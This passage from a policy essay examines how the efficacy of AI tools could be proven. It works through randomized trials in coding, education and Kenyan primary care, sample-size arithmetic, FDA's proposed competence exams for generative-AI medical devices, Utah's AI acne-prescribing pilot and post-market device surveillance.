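Two larger studies cover more recent tools, but neither is randomized. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data from 2022 to 2026 on more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. After adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180 percent more commits, which are small sets of saved changes. They worked on 50 percent more projects but produced only 30 percent more finished releases.

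Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the job that people still do. Suppose writing code is half the work behind a release, and review and testing are the other half. If AI halves the coding time, a release takes 75 percent as much work, so the same team can produce a third more releases. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output would only double.

They also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. A trial that counted commits would have found a very large benefit to developers, but would not have shown that the people who use software got no measurable benefit.

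*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per developer. The company reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. If practice explains the growth, a trial of a few weeks would miss most of the gain.

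The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered. But the developers who wrote the code gained speed partly by giving their colleagues more to check. An efficacy claim limited to benefits for the tool's users would leave out this extra work.

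He and colleagues compared each developer's output mainly with that person's earlier output, which controls for lasting differences in skill. But people may start using AI heavily just when they have more code to write, so the size of the effect is less certain than in a randomized trial, though developers in such a trial might have refused to work without AI for nine months.

Speedups can also overstate AI's benefit because AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher might use AI to build a data display in an hour instead of a week, but would not have bothered to build it without AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high. Both figures are self-reports, which METR's first trial gives good reason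 to distrust.

### Learning

People who use AI to finish a task may learn less from doing it. In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned classrooms to practise mathematics with books and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor. The tutor's prompt contained the solutions and told the model to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took a closed-book exam on similar problems:

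| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% (48 percent higher) | 27% (17 percent lower) |
| Tutor giving hints | 65% (127 percent higher) | 32% (no significant change) |

The plain chatbot passes only if the endpoint is the practice score rather than the exam score. Either endpoint could be right, since an office worker who will always have the chatbot may care only about the finished work, while a school wants students to be able to do the problems themselves.

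When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for answers, it was right only about half the time, but its errors do not seem to be the main reason for the lower exam scores. Bastani and colleagues think that students asked it for solutions they would otherwise have had to work out themselves. These students did not believe they had learned less. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so a regulator could not give a single answer to whether the model helps students learn mathematics.

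GPT-4 is now obsolete, and later trials have had better results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. They let a randomly chosen group use AI and gave them ChatGPT running GPT-4o. On a test without AI right afterwards, these students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. A week later the gain was 0.21. A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary, which makes results from different tests easier to compare.

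The chatbot these undergraduates used had no safeguards, like the plain chatbot in the Turkish school, but it helped them learn, possibly because most of those who used it asked for explanations. About 9 percent had it do the work for them, and their essays no longer had an advantage when they wrote without AI a week later. But students chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison between these groups is not randomized.

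The largest of these trials, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 with 7,200 students. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using AI tools designed by their instructors either immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Course evaluations did not improve, so a trial with student satisfaction as its endpoint would have found no benefit.

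The instructors made 33 types of tools, including practice tutors and simulated business meetings, and the trial was too small to show which ones worked. The trial by Li and colleagues is therefore good evidence for letting instructors design AI tools for their classes, but a company could not use it to prove the efficacy of any one product.

These gains do not show that the problem in the Turkish school has gone away. Contractor and Reyes describe a 2026 experiment in which software developers used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library and then did substantially worse on a test taken without AI. Better models could make the problem worse, since a student can copy more from a chatbot that is nearly always right than from one that is right half the time, but they could also explain the material better. Only a trial that tests people without AI can show which effect is larger.

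### Medicine

Early randomized trials of doctors using GPT-4 scored them on written cases, which is quick but can't measure whether patients' health improves. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics around Nairobi, tested a language model during actual patient visits. Its clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, type their notes, and the model reads them and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

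In a first study of nearly 40,000 visits, physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which ran on the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or dying.

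Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The trial therefore did not show that the tool helps patients recover, though the results make a large harm unlikely.

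Other outcomes looked better. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had AI. In an analysis that the researchers added afterwards, patients in the AI group spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre involved in the trial, announced it under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). The title is accurate, but the trial would count as a failure under the usual rule for drugs, because a good result on a secondary endpoint does not make up for missing the primary one.

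Better decisions may have made little difference to recovery because about 98 percent of patients had no treatment failure even without AI. Clinicians also often did not take the advice. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts judged the advice safe and appropriate in about 92 percent of them, but clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5 percent.

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent, but their best estimate of the effect was smaller, about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a drop from 2.0 to 1.5 percent would take about 32,000 patients, based on the usual sample-size formula and the researchers' own allowance for differences between clinicians. Agweyu and colleagues report that a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths could need more than 100,000.

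They say it is an open question what the main outcome should be for a general-purpose technology in a field as broad as primary care. A measure specific to one disease would miss most of what the tool does. A combined measure such as treatment failure covers every patient, but it counts a return visit the same as a death and includes many problems that no advice could have prevented.

### Choosing the comparator

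In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) compared AI tutoring with two alternatives in one trial. In summer 2026 their company, Handshake AI, recruited 2,383 students to prepare for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The researchers randomly assigned each student to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a live human tutor, or watching unrelated educational videos. Students took a practice test before and after.

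AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points compared with the videos (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Scores were almost the same with AI and human tutoring, with an estimated difference of 0.6 points in favour of the human tutors (90 percent confidence interval from 2.2 points in their favour to 1.0 in favour of AI). The comparison with videos matters to someone who can't afford a tutor, and the comparison with human tutors matters to a company thinking of replacing its tutors.

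Northcutt and colleagues counted the two kinds of tutoring as equivalent if the whole interval fell within 4.1 points of zero. That limit is generous, since AI tutoring could lose two-thirds of the benefit and still count as equivalent. The result is more convincing than the limit suggests, because even at the unfavourable end of the interval AI tutoring keeps most of the benefit. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a smaller trial that also compared AI with human tutors. Among 165 British pupils, those with AI support solved 66.2 percent of new problems, compared with 60.7 percent for those with human tutors alone.

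The videos were a weak comparison, because an hour with a textbook would probably have raised scores too. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger one. Pupils in English schools were randomly assigned to revise science for four weeks either with Medly, an AI tutoring platform, or with any other resources they liked, including other digital platforms. The Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher. But 31 percent of the pupils never took the final test, and dropout was higher in the control group, so the researchers treat the result as preliminary.

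Trials that compare working with AI to working without it are becoming harder to run and less useful. METR could not get developers to give up their tools, and it notes that such trials may become more expensive as working without AI takes more effort. Comparing a new model with last year's would avoid this problem and answer the question that most customers now face. But the difference will usually be smaller, and therefore more expensive to detect.

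### What fifty claims would cost

Statisticians express the size of an effect as d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. For a trial with two equal groups, the usual 5 percent significance test, and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, the number of people needed is:

**n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²**

The 1.96 comes from the significance test and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection. Because the formula squares d, halving the effect multiplies the number of people by four:

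| Effect (d) | People per group | People per trial | People for 50 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | 6,400 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 356 | 17,800 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 160,000 |

An effect of 0.2 is a realistic target, since it is about the size of the exam loss in the Turkish school and of the gain that Contractor and Reyes found after a week. If a new model improved on last year's by half that much, each trial would need 3,200 people instead of 800.

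The formula assumes that researchers assign individuals. Assigning whole classes or clinicians takes more participants, because students in the same class tend to do similarly well. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for 50 percent more patients for this reason, and the same allowance would raise 40,000 people to 60,000. Group assignment also helps explain why Li and colleagues' estimate is so imprecise despite their 7,200 students.

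A large developer would find it harder to recruit enough people than to pay them. At the $50 an hour that METR paid in its second trial, paying 40,000 people for four hours each would cost $8 million. A small company might not be able to afford that, and it would also find recruitment hard. Handshake AI invited about 70,000 students to get its 2,383 participants.

Time is a more serious problem. In autumn 2026 Google released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Proving that each model worked for 50 uses would have required 160,000 people. If Google had tested the models one after another, it would have had less than two weeks for each. The METR participant who held back tasks thought it would be a mistake to cite even the 2025 trial three months later.

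But much of the delay in published trials comes after researchers have collected the data. Penda's trial enrolled patients for 12 weeks. The researchers submitted their paper five months later, and the journal published it in June 2026, nearly a year after the last patient joined. A regulator could read the results as soon as the researchers had analysed them. Northcutt and colleagues ran their trial in two months, and Medly's took four weeks. The objection that models change faster than trials finish is therefore strongest for outcomes that take a long time to measure, such as cancers that appear within two years or skills that workers lose gradually.

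### Trials that continue across versions

In a platform trial, a design from medicine, products share a control group and can join or leave while the trial continues. Testing four models separately on one use takes eight groups of 400 people, or 3,200 people. With a shared control group, it takes five groups, or 2,000 people. For 50 uses, the total falls from 160,000 to 100,000, so most of the participants are still needed.

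*StudentBench* comes close to this design. All the AI tutors shared a control group, and new ones joined as they became available. But it had only about 150 recorded sessions for each AI tutor. By the formula, comparing two groups of 150 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 or larger, which is roughly 5 percentage points on these tests. That is nearly as large as the whole benefit of AI tutoring over the videos. The trial was large enough to show that AI tutoring works, but far too small to detect a modest improvement from one model to the next.

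If the students in a shared control group happen to do poorly, every tutor looks better than it is. When a model joins the trial in August, researchers should compare its students with control students who also joined in August, because those who signed up in June may have been more motivated. Researchers therefore have to keep recruiting control students for as long as new models join.

Harrison and colleagues propose repeating short trials and using evidence from each version to help evaluate the next. They point out that the underlying model may change quickly while the teaching method, such as giving practice questions with feedback, stays the same. An old result is weaker evidence for a new version when the effect tends to change more between versions.

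In Medly's trial, for example, the estimated effect was 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.48. Suppose a new version's effect typically differs from the old one's by 0.1 in either direction (one standard deviation). The likely range for the new version is then about 0.08 to 0.58, and a regulator could reasonably accept it without another trial. If the typical change is 0.2, the range is −0.09 to 0.75, and the company would need new data. Harrison and colleagues do not give a figure for the typical change, which would have to come from trials of several successive versions.

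A change of 0.2 is plausible even without a new model. In the Turkish school, the two chatbots differed only in their prompts, and their effects on exam scores differed by about 0.18 standard deviations, although that estimate is uncertain. A regulator could let a company carry results over to a new version if the teaching method and prompt stay the same, and require a new trial if either changes. The company could run the trial with a few hundred volunteers before release, or randomly choose which customers get the new version first.

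Old results are also more useful for some endpoints than for others. If a new model is better at the task, an earlier trial that found faster or more accurate work probably understates the present benefit. But an earlier trial that found a gain in later skill may overstate the benefit, because a student who can get the chatbot to do more of the homework may practise less. A company that claims its product helps people learn should therefore have to repeat its trials more often than one that claims only to save them time.

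## Competence tests in place of endpoints

The researchers who tested an AI adviser in Kenyan clinics left open which outcome best captures the benefit of a tool that covers all of primary care. Licensing boards face the same difficulty with doctors. They examine a new doctor on a sample of the skills the job needs, rather than waiting to see whether the doctor's patients live longer. A competency assessment would test an AI system in much the same way.

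FDA is considering this approach for medical devices that use generative AI. It described the idea in a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (August 18, 2026). The paper is not draft or final guidance, proposes no policy change, and does not address whether the approach would need new legal powers. Formal guidance could be years away. FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

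FDA has usually evaluated software by testing it on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that FDA doubts this is practical for generative devices because they may accept so many different inputs. *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (Harvard Business Review, 2024) had already argued that FDA's usual demand for proof of very specific clinical purposes would not work for generative AI.

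The consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), lists the academic work that FDA cites: Patel and Blumenthal (2026) in *JAMA Health Forum*, a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) in *JAMA*, and Freyer and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Medicine*. According to FDA's summary, quoted by Eglovitch, two recent studies find generative AI too broad, adaptive and opaque for the current device rules. They propose licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-examination and public reporting instead. FDA's own version is more modest, because the agency would still review a device for an intended use and would not license an AI doctor.

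### How risk would set the amount of evidence

FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is what the function does: it may give information, direct the user to act, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. FDA might ask for more evidence as the function's autonomy or the potential harm increases.

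In FDA's examples, advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid. Advice on adjusting insulin, or on whether to go to hospital with chest pain, ranks high, even though the AI takes no action itself. An AI that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The law firm Hall Render explains in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) that a company could not lower a chatbot's risk just by having it add "talk to your doctor". FDA would also consider how a realistic conversation develops, since one that begins with general information can drift into instructions. It treats both missing emergencies and sending people to hospital unnecessarily as harms.

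Covington notes that FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits the three existing risk classes for devices. The grid also measures only how much harm an error could cause. If FDA scaled evidence by risk alone, a chatbot for minor rashes could reach the market after light testing even if it helped nobody.

### What the exam would cover

FDA calls the first stage device benchmarking. Testers would examine the final product that users see, including its prompts, safeguards and interface, and not just the foundation model underneath. Two companies could build on the same model, and one product could pass while the other failed. FDA lists ten elements, from which testers would choose according to the device's use and risk:

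| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing danger | How soon the device notices an emergency as a conversation develops, and whether it raises false alarms |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Whether users can talk or trick it into other tasks; refusing too much also counts as a failure |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | False confidence where evidence is disputed or out of date |
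| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients who need different treatment |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions, and whether it settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers | Doses that depend on weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether patients understand it, and whether it pressures them or invites too much trust |
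| Generalizability | Robustness | Consistency when testers repeat or reword a question, or ask it late in a long conversation |
| Generalizability | Subgroups | Performance across populations, dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic skills | Multistep tasks | Safe planning, noticing when a tool fails, and checking with a person before anything irreversible |

A competence test can be much broader than a set of medical exam questions. In the Oxford study of medical advice, some participants didn't tell the chatbot about important symptoms, which an exam question would have included. A test of information gathering could identify a chatbot that doesn't ask about them.

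The company would fix the scoring and the pass marks in advance, as in a drug trial. The experts who grade open-ended answers would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. FDA says a language model might do the grading instead, provided it is also independent of both. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes grading by models as one of three basic methods, alongside benchmarks and human evaluation, and assesses each for rigour, practicality and scale.

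Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, has argued for AI graders since 2024. It suggests that experts could grade 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and use them to train a model to grade the rest. That would save a lot of money. But even a grader from another company may have learned the same outdated guideline as the device and would then mark the device's mistake as correct, so experts would have to keep checking a sample of the grades.

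FDA also recognizes that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data, may have become too easy, or may not reflect real patients. According to the law firm WSGR, the agency asks whether outside organizations could keep test cases secret and run parts of the exam.

### Moving from the exam to the clinic

Because benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use, FDA would add a second stage, clinical confirmation. It describes five forms, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

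1. **Retrospective evaluation:** the device works through inputs from real patients after the event.
2. **Shadow deployment:** the device runs during live care, but its outputs stay hidden from the people giving that care.
3. **Standardized patients:** trained actors play patients who consult the device.
4. **Clinician adjudication:** clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. **Prospective study:** researchers plan a study in advance and follow the results, sometimes with random assignment.

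Of the five, only the prospective study is designed to show whether patients do better, yet FDA says it might not require one in every case. Nobody acts on a device's output in a shadow deployment, so it can't help or harm anyone. Tests with actors can't measure recovery because the actors aren't ill. Clinicians can judge whether advice was good, but clinicians in the Kenyan trial often did not follow good advice, and their patients did not clearly recover better.

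FDA is also interested in virtual patients, which would let companies test conversations automatically. Simulated patients in the Oxford study did not behave like real ones, and FDA asks how companies should account for such differences.

### As good as a median clinician

Many medical questions have no single correct answer. FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the standard of care, or with "a median clinician in practice". The test would then be whether the device does as well as a reference clinician on the same task, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

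The two comparators can lead to different results. Suppose a panel agrees on the best plan for each of 100 cases. The median family doctor chooses that plan in 80 cases and the device in 85, so the device does better than the median doctor but worse than the panel. If the panel was wrong in some of the other 15 cases, the device may have been marked wrong for a correct answer. The test can't show that the device is better than the panel, because the panel's opinion defines the correct answer.

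Neither comparison establishes a benefit to patients. Someone with an excellent doctor could be worse off switching to a device that only matches the median doctor, and someone who would otherwise wait six months for an appointment might benefit from a device well below that level. FDA asks whether it should sometimes compare a device with the care patients would get without it, such as a delayed specialist review or no treatment. An efficacy claim needs this comparison. FDA also notes that the right thing to test may be the clinician and the device working together.

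### The response

FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice on how to regulate these devices, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Innolitics, which said it would file a comment, supports the approach. It particularly likes the idea of a common exam, because FDA's reviewers could compare scores across products instead of assessing a different test from each company.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and AI developers, is more critical. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it supports using the two axes to manage risk but warns against sharp boundaries. It argues that if a small difference in a device's position greatly changed the evidence required, companies would design products around the boundary instead of the risk. The Chamber also opposes broad claims of "competency", which it thinks imply a general,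 humanlike ability. It wants FDA to test devices on specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when to escalate.

Those tasks are very close to FDA's own elements, so the two exams might look alike, but a company could conclude different things from a pass. Under the Chamber's approach, a device that passed a test of gathering information would have shown only that it can gather information. This is the more cautious inference, although it comes from a business group that also wants to avoid excessive regulation.

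Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the new terms, benchmarking and clinical confirmation, add much. They essentially describe two steps that device makers already carry out: verification, which checks that a product meets its specification, and validation, which checks that it meets users' needs. Lenz's more serious objection is that the pass mark for each subject tested should follow from a specification of what the device must do, and FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a product whose outputs vary.

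The comparison with doctors also raises a question of jurisdiction, because US states license doctors while FDA regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

### Why a sample of tasks might be enough

The case for examining AI systems as we examine professionals can be put in four steps:

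1. We license people after testing them on a sample of the tasks in their profession.
2. For people, performance on the sample predicts performance on the other tasks.
3. A model's skills hang together in the same way.
4. A sample of tasks is therefore enough for a model too.

The second premise is only partly true. Doctors work under supervision for years before practising alone, which would make little sense if an exam were enough to show that they were ready. The exam also relies on abilities that nobody tests because almost every candidate has them, such as noticing that a patient has left the room.

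The third premise is weaker. In 2023 an early version of ChatGPT got a passing score on the US medical licensing exam. That autumn, GPT-4, a newer model, correctly answered the high school mathematics problems in the Turkish trial only about half the time. We would expect a person who had passed the medical exam to do much better.

In the Oxford study's medical task, models tested without users named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases but chose the right level of care in only about 56 percent. Doctors might also find choosing the level of care harder than diagnosis. Even so, an exam that tested only diagnosis would have passed models that could not reliably tell people whether to call an ambulance.

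Later models are better at all of this, but their skills still seem uneven. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's benchmark index but scored 17 points apart on its small set of office tasks.

Even if benchmark scores correlate strongly, as a defender of the third premise could reply, a buyer can't infer from this that a model is good enough at an untested task. The correlation only helps the buyer guess which of two models will be better at it. Suppose every model scores 40 points lower on choosing the level of care than on diagnosis. The correlation would be perfect, but a model that scored 95 percent on diagnosis would still choose the wrong level of care in 45 percent of cases. A pass mark on a human exam works because we know roughly what else people with that score can do, and we don't know this for a new model.

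FDA's list partly avoids the problem by testing ten elements separately. An examiner could then infer that a model will handle an emergency well from its performance on many similar emergencies, rather than from its knowledge of guidelines. The argument for sampling is much stronger when limited this way, but it requires a list of all the skills that matter, including those that human examiners take for granted.

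Human licensing also relies on checks outside the exam. A careless doctor can lose their licence or face a lawsuit, and colleagues may notice mistakes that the exam could not reveal. These risks give doctors a reason to refer difficult cases to someone else. A model has no licence or savings to lose, so the law has to hold a company or a person responsible.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that health care providers want liability placed on developers, who they say are best equipped to evaluate the tools. This would give developers a reason to look for failures that a competence exam misses. If clinicians were liable instead, they might have to check every answer themselves, which could use up the time the device was meant to save.

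### What 3,000 clean cases prove

Even a good sample leaves room for rare failures. Suppose a device handles 3,000 independent test cases without a critical failure, such as telling someone with a heart attack to stay at home. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n**

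For 3,000 cases, the bound is about 0.1 percent. The device may never fail, but the test can't rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 10,000 critical failures in 10 million uses.

| Cases without a critical failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

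Whether a critical error rate of 0.1 percent is acceptable depends on the alternative. If clinicians made critical errors in 0.5 percent of the same cases, they would make 50,000 in 10 million consultations, compared with 10,000 for the device, which would be a clear improvement on that measure. But different doctors tend to miss different things, so a second opinion often catches a mistake. Millions of people using the same model may all get the same wrong answer, and asking it again may not correct the error.

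The bound also holds only if the test cases resemble real ones. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 cases concern overdoses and the device handles all 30 correctly. The upper bound for overdoses alone is still 9.5 percent. If overdoses make up a larger share of real questions than of test cases, the overall figure of 0.1 percent is too low. Testers can write more overdose cases until they have enough, whereas a trial has to wait for such patients to arrive.

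Writing more cases helps less if they are alike. A company could produce 3,000 cases by rewording 300 situations ten times each. If the device always succeeds or always fails on all ten versions of a situation, the company has effectively tested 300 cases, and the bound is 1 percent. The bound also depends on grading. If graders notice only 80 percent of critical failures, finding none in 3,000 independent cases gives a bound of about 0.125 percent.

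### Supervised practice in Utah

Doctors in training take on more responsibility as their supervisors gain confidence in them. Utah is trying something similar with an AI from Nolla Health. On October 5, 2026, the AI began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company calls a US first. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions.

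*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterward for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

Much of the protection for patients comes from keeping the list narrow. By the formula above, 100 correct prescriptions would put an upper bound of 3 percent on the error rate, and 500 would lower it to 0.6 percent. Those bounds may be reasonable for an acne cream, but they are weak for a drug that could kill someone. On FDA's grid, the AI becomes more autonomous while the likely consequences of an error stay limited.

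The weekly sample can detect common errors but will be slow to find rare ones. If physicians check 20 prescriptions a week and 1 in 100 is wrong, they have an 18 percent chance of catching an error in the first week and an 87 percent chance of catching at least one within ten weeks. These figures assume that they recognize an error when they see it. At the software company that doubled its output with AI, human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Physicians who have seen hundreds of good prescriptions may also become less careful.

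A physician's approval shows that a prescription was appropriate, but not whether the patient's skin improved or whether the patient did better than with an ordinary appointment. To find out, Utah could randomly offer some patients the AI and others a doctor's visit, then compare their skin after three months. If the underlying model changed, it would also be unclear whether the count should restart from zero, as it would if a different trainee took over.

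### Examining a model with no defined role

The acne prescriber is easy to examine because its job is narrow. An examiner has to know a system's role to decide which skills to test, how often to include each situation, and what standard to apply. Some items on FDA's list make no sense without a defined role. For example, a general-purpose model can't fail a test of staying within scope if its scope is anything a user might ask.

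Some elements of efficacy testing would carry over to general-purpose models. A regulator could test any chatbot before release for false confidence, for consistent answers to reworded questions, and for how well it serves people with different dialects or levels of literacy. Somewhat like a school-leaving certificate, a pass would be useful evidence of general competence but not proof that the chatbot can do a particular job.

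A regulator could go further by examining the model in a set of common roles, such as tutor, bookkeeper and support agent. Each role covers many uses, so the list would be shorter than a list of separate efficacy claims. An exam with 3,000 cases for each of 50 roles would have 150,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, expert grading would take 25,000 hours, or about 12 people working full time for a year. Automated graders could reduce this to days, and the developer could repeat the exam for every new version. The 50 trials in the earlier estimate would need 40,000 participants each time. The exam takes fewer resources because it tests only whether the model does the work to a given standard, which is easier to establish than whether people are better off with it.

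FDA's rule about testing the final product also creates a difficulty when a developer sells access to its model, because other companies decide what to build with it and their products may not exist when the model comes out. The developer could not take the exam for them, so a company that turns the model into a bookkeeping tool would have to take it itself.

FDA's proposed master file is one way the two companies could share the work. A model developer could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about its model's design, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, its results for different groups of patients, and its commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that their own devices were safe and effective. According to Innolitics, FDA recognizes that developers have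 "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the file useful. A developer might cooperate if its customers began choosing models that came with a master file.

This division of work would not cover a chatbot that a developer sells directly to the public. It is a finished product, so testers could examine it as users see it, but its developer has not said what job it is for. A regulator would have to choose which roles to test it in, perhaps based on how people used the previous version.

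## What evidence gathered after release can show

A competence exam can show that a model does good work, but not that using it makes people better off. A released model has far more users than any trial could recruit, so a regulator could let a developer sell the model first and prove its efficacy later. Medical devices are a useful test of this idea because US law already requires their makers to report problems after sale.

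### How FDA watches devices after sale

A device maker must tell FDA when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would probably contribute to one if it happened again. The maker usually has 30 days to report, or 5 if the problem needs urgent action. Hospitals and importers also have reporting duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

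A company that finds a defect may recall the device, which often means correcting it, for example with a software update, rather than taking it back. FDA can also order a company to run a study, either as a condition of premarket approval or, for some higher-risk devices, after the device is on sale. Such a study could have a comparison group and test for benefit. But only 21 of the 1,614 entries on FDA's AI list came through premarket approval, so FDA has rarely been able to make a study a condition of approving an AI device.

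The audit of the evidence behind 691 AI devices also found 489 events reported after sale. These events involved 36 of the devices (5.2 percent) and consisted of 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and 1 death.

In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. A laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app together accounted for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98 percent of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in their own breakdown the four product categories with the most reports account for only 82 percent.

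A large number of reports doesn't mean that a product is bad. Some users of the glucose monitor made mistakes, such as using expired test strips, and the two companies may report more diligently than others. The reports are also incomplete. None of the 943 includes the location of the event, and about a third have no date. Two are classified as deaths, but the caller didn't blame the device in either case.

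Recalls are rarer. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 182 recalls involving 60 of 950 devices, counting a recall once for each device it covered. About 43 percent came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference could be due to age, since a device cleared in 2024 could only have had an early recall. When Lee and colleagues allowed for this, they estimated that about 3.4 percent of devices had a recall in their first year, and that the risk then fell to about 1.6 percent a year over the next two. Companies seem to discover many defects soon after customers start using a device.

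It is less clear whether better evidence before sale would have prevented these recalls. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical study were recalled, compared with 2.6 percent of those with one. After they adjusted for other differences, the estimated risk of recall for a typical device in its first year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

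Hardware was a much stronger predictor of recalls. Companies had recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combined software with equipment, compared with 2.1 percent of software sold alone. A recall for a weak battery or a noisy scanner is not evidence of whether the AI helps.

### Why reports miss a lack of benefit

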